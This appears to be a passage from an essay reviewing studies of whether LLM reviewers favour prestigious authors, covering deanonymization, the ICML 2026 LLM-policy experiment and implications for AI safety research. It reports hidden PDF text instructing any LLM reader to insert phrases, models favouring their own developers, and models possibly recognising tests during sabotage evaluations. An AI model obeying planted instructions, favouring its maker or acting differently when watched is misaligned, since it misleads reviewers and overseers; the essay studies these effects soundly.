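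Manzoor and Shah's conclusion assumes that nothing else changed one group's reviews more than the other's between 2017 and 2018. An editor testing an LLM reviewer doesn't need that assumption, because the editor controls the bylines. The editor submits every paper equally often under elite and obscure bylines, so a paper's topic can't indicate which kind of byline it had. The editor then deletes any mention of the authors from the reviews and trains a program to guess which kind of byline each review came from. If the program is right clearly more than half the time on papers it was not trained on, the byline has changed the text.

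Such a program can show that the reviews differ, but not that the difference is unfair. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) explains that fairness depends on what the reviewed paper claims. Asking for experiments in English is unfair to a study of Korean word structure that makes no claims about other languages, but reasonable if the paper claims that its method works in many languages.

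Barkhordar and colleagues had experts label 529 review comments with this in mind. They then gave six models the comments, along with the full review and the paper's title and abstract. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A model might be able to identify comments about credentials in the same way, but some unfairness wouldn't show in any single review. For example, a request for an extra experiment may look reasonable even if the model makes it only when the listed authors are little known.

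## What follows for peer review

A journal whose LLM reviewer favours prestigious authors can hide the byline from it. This takes very little effort, and Howell and colleagues point out that a journal can enforce it mechanically, since a model has access only to the text it receives. Hiding the byline also removes the effects measured by swapping bylines, because a model can't respond to a difference between two names if it receives neither. But the model may still be able to work out who wrote the paper.

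### Recognising the authors of anonymous papers

Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from the ten PNAS papers in their study, but GPT-4o mini still identified who wrote six of them. The model had no internet access, and its training data ended before the journal published the papers, but preprints, working papers and press coverage had circulated earlier. It stopped recognising the authors once the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. A journal could also alter these, but doing so might change what a submission claims.

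*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether models can infer who wrote papers they have not seen before. Qwen2.5-72B was given the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 and 2025, each with five candidate authors who worked on similar topics. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so 11% of the time.

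Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the people did worse than chance. The people also left the true author out of their top four 39% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Something about the candidates or the scoring may have put them at a disadvantage, so it is better to compare the model with chance than with the people. Choosing among five names is also much easier than naming an author unaided. When Gloire and Mitra let models answer freely in a pilot, the results were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

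Newer models can often name one of a paper's authors from its text, without a list of candidates or web access. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested this on 120 computational linguistics papers that appeared on arXiv in October 2026, after Claude Fable 5.2's training data ended. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named an author for 46% of the papers, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22.5%.

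Removing obvious clues helps only a little. Fable 5.2 identified authors for 72% of the papers that cited their authors' own work, and still did so for 42% of those that did not. The subject alone can reveal an author. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on each problem, telling it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. For 53% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. Having another model rewrite papers to disguise their style reduced Opus 5.5's success at naming authors only from 35% to 31%.

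Models mostly recognise people whose work they already know. Desai and colleagues also tested Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 unpublished reviews from ICML 2020. It identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated very familiar, and for none of those by people it rated unfamiliar. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models' memory of older papers. Given a title and year, three models had error rates above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. Gloire and Mitra found almost no difference between senior and junior authors, but they gave their models the names.

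Blinding therefore hides little-known authors better than famous ones. If recognising an author raises the score, famous authors will keep part of their advantage even under blinding. No published study appears to have tested whether recognition raises scores. A model that can name an author when asked may not use that information when writing a review. Comparing the scores of recognised and unrecognised papers would not show whether it does, because well-known authors may write better papers.

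A more informative test would add the true names to papers by equally famous authors, only some of whom the model had recognised. If the model already gives credit to authors it recognises, adding their names should raise their scores less. Blinding would still be worthwhile in that case, because it would halve the average prestige effect even if the model recognised half of the famous authors' papers and gave those papers the full benefit of the name.

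Web search should be off during a blinded review, since a model could quickly find a preprint with the same title. Search can also expose people through much weaker clues. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that an agent with internet access could identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. But a model without search is worse at judging whether a result is new, so a journal could run the literature search separately and give the model the results, minus any preprint of the submission.

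### Instructions, rubrics and panels

Telling a model to ignore who wrote a paper is as easy as hiding that information, but much less reliable. Howell and colleagues cite two studies of other high-stakes decisions in which instructions to be fair produced superficial or unstable improvements. Khan and colleagues likewise found that telling models not to favour any news outlet made little difference. In *Justice in Judgment*, one model wrote that an affiliation should not affect its review, but then gave the paper a lower score.

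*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that GPT-5-mini's reviews were highly sensitive to the guidance it received. But an instruction to be stricter could lower every score by a point without changing the gap between the scores for two bylines. An editor can confirm that a file contains no names by looking at it, but needs a controlled test to confirm that an instruction works.

The evidence for fixed scoring rubrics is also weak. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used one standard prompt, based on official review guidelines, for every paper, and all nine models still favoured the stronger universities. They did not compare it with a looser prompt, so the rubric may have reduced the effect without removing it. Scoring several criteria separately doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because a famous name or a confident tone can raise the marks for evidence as well as the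 overall score. Rubrics seem more promising when they include questions with checkable answers, such as whether a figure in the abstract matches the results table. Alharbi found that models detected more errors when asked to make such checks, but the experiment showed no clear prestige effect, so it couldn't test whether the checks would reduce one.

A panel of different models can cancel out their individual quirks, but not a preference they share. The panel's prestige effect is the average of its members' effects. A panel of the nine models in *Justice in Judgment* would still have favoured the stronger universities. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, using only GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave famous authors no advantage, would have been fairer than averaging all five models.

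Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes was

number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

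With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Judging sentences is very different from reviewing papers, but models trained on similar text could plausibly share assumptions about universities too.

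*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of two to five models on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Panels that varied the prompt and rating scale as well as the model always had less bias than panels of the same size that varied only the model. A journal could build a panel this way, but it should test the whole panel for a prestige effect and compare it with the best single model.

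### What official policy can and cannot reach

All of these remedies depend on the journal controlling the model, but many reviewers use chatbots on their own. ICML 2026 had two policies for its human reviewers. One banned LLMs altogether. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

To test the policies, the conference took the papers whose authors would accept either one and randomly assigned 10% of them to the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports almost identical outcomes for the 1,686 papers under the ban and the 15,191 under the permissive policy. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. A second comparison used 940 papers that had reviews from people randomly assigned to each policy. The two groups' scores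 differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

Many reviewers broke the rules, however. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Nearly a quarter of the permissive group said they had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review. These figures may be too low, because the survey excluded reviewers the conference had caught, and others may not have wanted to admit a violation.

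Enforcement caught far fewer people. The organisers hid text in the PDFs covered by the ban, instructing any LLM that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. This flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews.

The experiment measured the effect of assigning a policy, not the effect of using an LLM, because reviewers in both groups used LLMs heavily. The ban did change behaviour: Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, classified 52.2% of the sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. The experiment did not test prestige effects, because the organisers did not vary the authors' identities.

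A single-blind journal can reduce the risk from private chatbot use, without detecting it, by sending referees the manuscript and the authors' details in separate files. The referees would still know who the authors were, but a manuscript they uploaded to a chatbot would not include the names. Some ICML survey respondents suggested that conferences provide an approved LLM that keeps a record of its use. Organisers could then also remove names and turn off web search, but reviewers could still use another tool.

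Policies should cover editors too. ICML gave its area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 47% had used an LLM for that work, often to edit their writing or combine the reviewers' views. A prestige effect at this stage could change the outcome even if every reviewer followed the rules.

### Comparing the uses by risk

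Looking for errors is the safest use of a language model in peer review, because a person can check each error the model reports. Human reviewers also miss many weaknesses. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites an experiment in which reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript. It also cites a small test in which GPT-4, now long out of date, found the planted errors in 7 of 13 short computer science papers.

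Editors may mistake a short list of errors for proof that a paper is sound. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a reviewing system on papers their authors withdrew because of errors. In mathematics, the system raised a concern similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in only 24.8% of papers. In a separate test on finding contradictions, pooling reviews improved detection. The largest gain usually came from the second review, and detection was still improving with six. Pooling therefore seems more useful for finding errors than for scoring, since a real mistake needs to appear in only one review, but it will probably also produce more false alarms.

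Having a model draft comments is riskier. A referee can correct the draft but may not notice what a byline has led the model to leave out. One ICML reviewer said an LLM had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgment. Referees who want help with drafting should write down their own assessment first and give the model an anonymized manuscript.

Scores are harder to correct because a number gives an editor nothing specific to check. They can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to prestige. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that GPT-5-mini agreed fairly well with human reviewers on stronger papers but rated weaker ones too generously. Scores are easiest to defend when an editor considers them alongside human reviews.

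Desk rejection carries the most risk, because a paper can be turned down before any referee has read it. Even a small penalty can matter here. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the journal rejects everything below a cutoff that excludes 30% of papers. A penalty of 0.1 points for authors at obscure universities would raise their rejection rate to about 34%.

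The only direct evidence on desk rejection is reassuring but weak. Howell and colleagues found that a less prestigious university raised GPT-4o mini's desk-rejection rate by 0.02 percentage points, which was not significant. But the overall rate was almost exactly 10% across ten papers, so the model probably rejected one paper nearly every time and the others hardly ever. If so, none of the papers was close enough to the threshold for a byline to matter. For now, a model should at most flag papers for an editor to read, not reject any itself.

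### What a journal should disclose and test

Porsdam Mann and colleagues pass on a suggestion that anyone who uses AI in peer review disclose the model version, the prompts and the date. A journal that uses AI scores should also tell authors whether the model saw their names or could search the web, which decisions the scores can affect, and how to ask for a human to reconsider. Authors could tailor papers to a published prompt, so a conference might wait to release it until its decisions are final, but it should publish the results of any bias tests from the start.

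Before relying on the scores, the journal should run the test of bylines and planted flaws described earlier. If it plans to hide names, it should also ask the model in separate sessions who wrote each paper, and report how often the model is right for well-known and little-known authors. A high success rate would mean the journal could not describe the review as fully anonymous, though it would not prove that the scores are biased.

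The journal also needs evidence that the scores are useful. It can send a random sample of low-scoring papers to human referees without telling them the scores. If the referees like many of those papers, the model is not fit for screening, even if it shows no prestige effect. The journal should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, even to a newer version from the same company.

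## What follows for AI safety research

Much AI safety research appears as forum posts, laboratory reports and preprints, so there is often no editor to hide the authors' names or test the model that reads the work. The main experiments that swapped bylines used economics papers, PNAS articles and general machine-learning submissions, and did not single out safety papers or use forum posts. Any claim that credentials sway models' judgments of safety research is therefore an inference from other fields.

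### How models judge safety research now

At least one laboratory already uses models to select and check safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of small language models. Four agents surveyed the literature. Five others read the survey, searched the web, ranked candidate methods and wrote a short paper about their choice before testing it. The same model also checked each method's code and compared it with the paper. Authors' credentials could have influenced which earlier work entered the survey but had little chance to influence the results, because a separate program scored the trained models on benchmarks.

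Many safety questions have no such benchmark, so models have to rely on judgment to answer them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two safety research proposals at a time and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. It used 92 pairs for which a researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers' scores matched that preference about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5's choices matched it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were within the range expected from guessing. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

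Baig and colleagues did not vary the proposals' authors, so their results don't directly show whether prestige affects a model's judgments, although a model that gets little information from a text may rely more on the authors' names. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before discussing the proposals, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

Models do much better at choosing experiments when someone else has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Both the models and the experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

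The problems came with a clear score, and the test did not cover deciding which problems are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the older Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had the method. The drop was not statistically significant, but Opus 5 was also near chance on the safety proposals. Skill at improving a measurable result apparently does not guarantee good judgment about which safety research to do.

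The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A reviewer with the same habit might accept a safety improvement that is only noise.

Some evidence on judging research outside journals comes from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes their reports. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared those evaluations with ones by six models on 57 papers. GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as those agreed with one another. However, the models' scores fell in a narrower range, and the models were inconsistent at finding the problems that experts had raised.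 An earlier version, *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and Zhang, 2025), found that GPT-5 Pro gave higher ratings than the experts and reported less uncertainty about them. It also set out plans to test models for triaging new work.

GPT-5 Pro, which is now an old model, received the same PDFs as the experts. Working papers normally show their authors' names, so some of the agreement between models and experts could come from the same authors' reputations influencing both.

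### Why the field may be exposed

A safety post by an unaffiliated author may carry only a name or a pseudonym, while a report from a leading laboratory carries one of the best-known names in technology. This difference is more like the one between a little-published author and a famous one than the one between two universities. In other fields, the difference between little-published and famous authors produced fairly large effects.

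A laboratory's name is also unusually hard to interpret. It is a good reason to believe that the authors could test an unreleased model, which outsiders usually cannot do. But it also signals a conflict of interest, as a drug company's name does on a trial of its own drug. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model the company built and sells, reports that the model has "no new concerning alignment properties". Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment assessment, giving it a near-final draft of that section and relevant internal discussions.

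Mistakes about safety may be harder to correct than mistakes in other fields. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that later experiments usually expose a false result, whereas an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Their paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, contains no experiments.

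### Do models favour their own developers?

The best test, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. It measured how much more favourably each company's models treated that company's own controversies, after allowing for differences between models and between stories. On a scale where 0 means no partiality towards the developer and 1 means total partiality, the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant partiality.

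At each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model tested was the least partial. That could be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper also used models to grade the answers and found no favouritism in the grades, but the graders did not know which company's model had written each answer.

Judging a transcript is closer to safety work than discussing the news is. *Section 4b*, which summarises part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when the prompt attributes it to Claude. Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured such transcripts, but the effect was below 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

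In other tests, some models did not favor their own developer or its models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post tagged with an AI company's name and then estimated how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence. GPT-5.5's estimate stayed the same when the company was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it was Google. According to *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the names of Anthropic's models and put its own family last.

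A model that seems to favor its developer may instead be reflecting that company's public reputation. A commenter on *Value Leakage* objected that Gemini, which Anthropic did not make, reproduced most of the shift that Claude models showed for Anthropic. Both may have learned the same reputation in training. One way to separate reputation from loyalty is to vary which company the prompt presents as the model's developer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company the prompt implied had made them, even an invented one.

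None of these tests changed the laboratory named on a research paper. They make it plausible that some models favour a developer's research, but give little idea of how strongly.

### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose an independent researcher posts a correct criticism of a popular test for deception. A safety team has a model score 1,000 documents, including the criticism, and reads the top 50. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a typical document has a 5% chance of being read. A penalty of 0.3 points for unknown authors, roughly the average gap Zhao and colleagues found between famous and little-published authors, would cut that chance to 2.6%. Even a penalty of 0.1 points would cut it to 4.0%.

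When a model ranks posts for a team, authors never learn that their posts were ranked, so they can't appeal as they could after a rejection letter from a journal. The team also doesn't find out what it missed.

The opposite error is to examine a famous laboratory too lightly. Imagine a report that a new model never sabotaged its work in 1,000 trials, when the prompts made it obvious that the trials were tests. Suppose 20% of such reports have a serious flaw, and a reviewing model normally catches 60% of those flaws but only 30% when it sees the laboratory's name. If it never raises false alarms,

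chance that a cleared report is flawed = flawed and missed ÷ (flawed and missed + sound)

With normal scrutiny this is 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9%. With light scrutiny it is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or about 15%. Someone who trusted the review would underestimate the risk and have no sign that the model had checked the report less carefully.

The evidence for this second error is weak. Elite affiliations did not make the two models Alharbi tested significantly worse at catching planted flaws, but none of those affiliations was with the models' developers.

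### When many groups use the same model

A good proposal that one funder overlooks may still succeed with another. If five funders judge independently and each has a 30% chance of shortlisting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five rely on the same model and it gives them the same verdict, the chance is only 30%. Different prompts and random variation would put the real figure in between. Similarly, five reviews of a flawed safety claim by one model may all miss the same flaw and look like five independent confirmations.

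Bowkis and colleagues worry about this problem at a larger scale. Ten papers may each offer evidence that a model is safe, yet all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Agents that share weights and training data may be especially likely to make the same assumption, and they may produce more papers than people can check. Having an agent pick out the most important papers leaves fewer to check, but the conclusions then depend on the agent's choice. If prestige influences that choice, the selected papers could also come mostly from a few laboratories that share methods.

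Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps not much. In Kohli's study of a much simpler task, nine models were only about as useful as two independent ones. Human researchers also share assumptions and admire the same people, so what matters is whether models make judgments more uniform than they already are. Bowkis and colleagues describe no experiment that tests this.

### What busy readers miss

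If a biased model doesn't read the work, often nobody will. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had experts rate criticisms of arguments on subjects that included AI safety, and rating even a short criticism typically took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 1,000 criticisms would take one person about 167 hours. A team with that much to read will probably choose work by authors it already knows. A 2.6% chance of reaching the team through a model is unfair to an unknown author but better than no chance.

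A model may also detect things that people overlook. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of safety researchers' disagreements about proposals came from someone misreading the text and 9% from someone not knowing about earlier work. Close reading and wide searching are easy for a model. Liu and colleagues found that models cited researchers further from an author's own circle than human authors did, although the models were also biased towards highly cited papers.

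This is a good argument for having models read everything, but a weaker one for letting them decide what people read. A team could hide the authors' names, ask the model to look for specific errors and unfamiliar arguments, and still read a random sample of the work it ranked low.

### An experiment on safety papers

A research group could test for both errors by adapting the byline and planted-flaw test to about 100 recent safety papers and posts, with their authors' permission. These should report work that either a laboratory or an independent researcher could have done, such as experiments on openly available models. Otherwise a reviewer might reasonably doubt that an independent author had done the work.

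Each paper would appear in a sound and a flawed version under four bylines: Anthropic, OpenAI, an unknown independent researcher and none. Suitable flaws would include

- a test whose files or prompts reveal to the model that it is a test;
- training data built from the benchmark that measures success;
- an improvement smaller than the variation between repeated runs;
- a claim about real use that the experiments do not support.

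Claude, GPT and Gemini models would then review every file, with web search off. Three repeats would make 7,200 reviews. The researchers would record the scores and whether each review caught the flaw. If the models caught the flaw less often under a laboratory byline, that would be direct evidence that they scrutinize those papers less closely.

Using models from three companies also makes it possible to separate loyalty from reputation:

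Claude's extra favouritism = (Claude's score for Anthropic − Claude's score for OpenAI) − (Gemini's score for Anthropic − Gemini's score for OpenAI)

If Claude scored the same papers 0.3 points higher under Anthropic's name than under OpenAI's, and Gemini scored them 0.2 points higher, only 0.1 points would be specific to Claude. Google competes with both companies, so Gemini is not a perfectly neutral reference. Adding an open model from a university would help.

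Researchers could use the 951 criticisms collected by Cooper and colleagues to test whether models overlook unknown critics. Experts rated the criticisms for correctness and strength, and early in the project they stopped seeing who or what had written each one, because knowing could bias them. Researchers could attach well-known and unknown names to strong and weak criticisms of the same argument, then ask a model which ones a busy reader should see. They would have to choose the pairs carefully, because the dataset's model-written criticisms are disproportionately weak and often easy to recognise. A model could therefore rank the criticisms sensibly by their style, without following the arguments.
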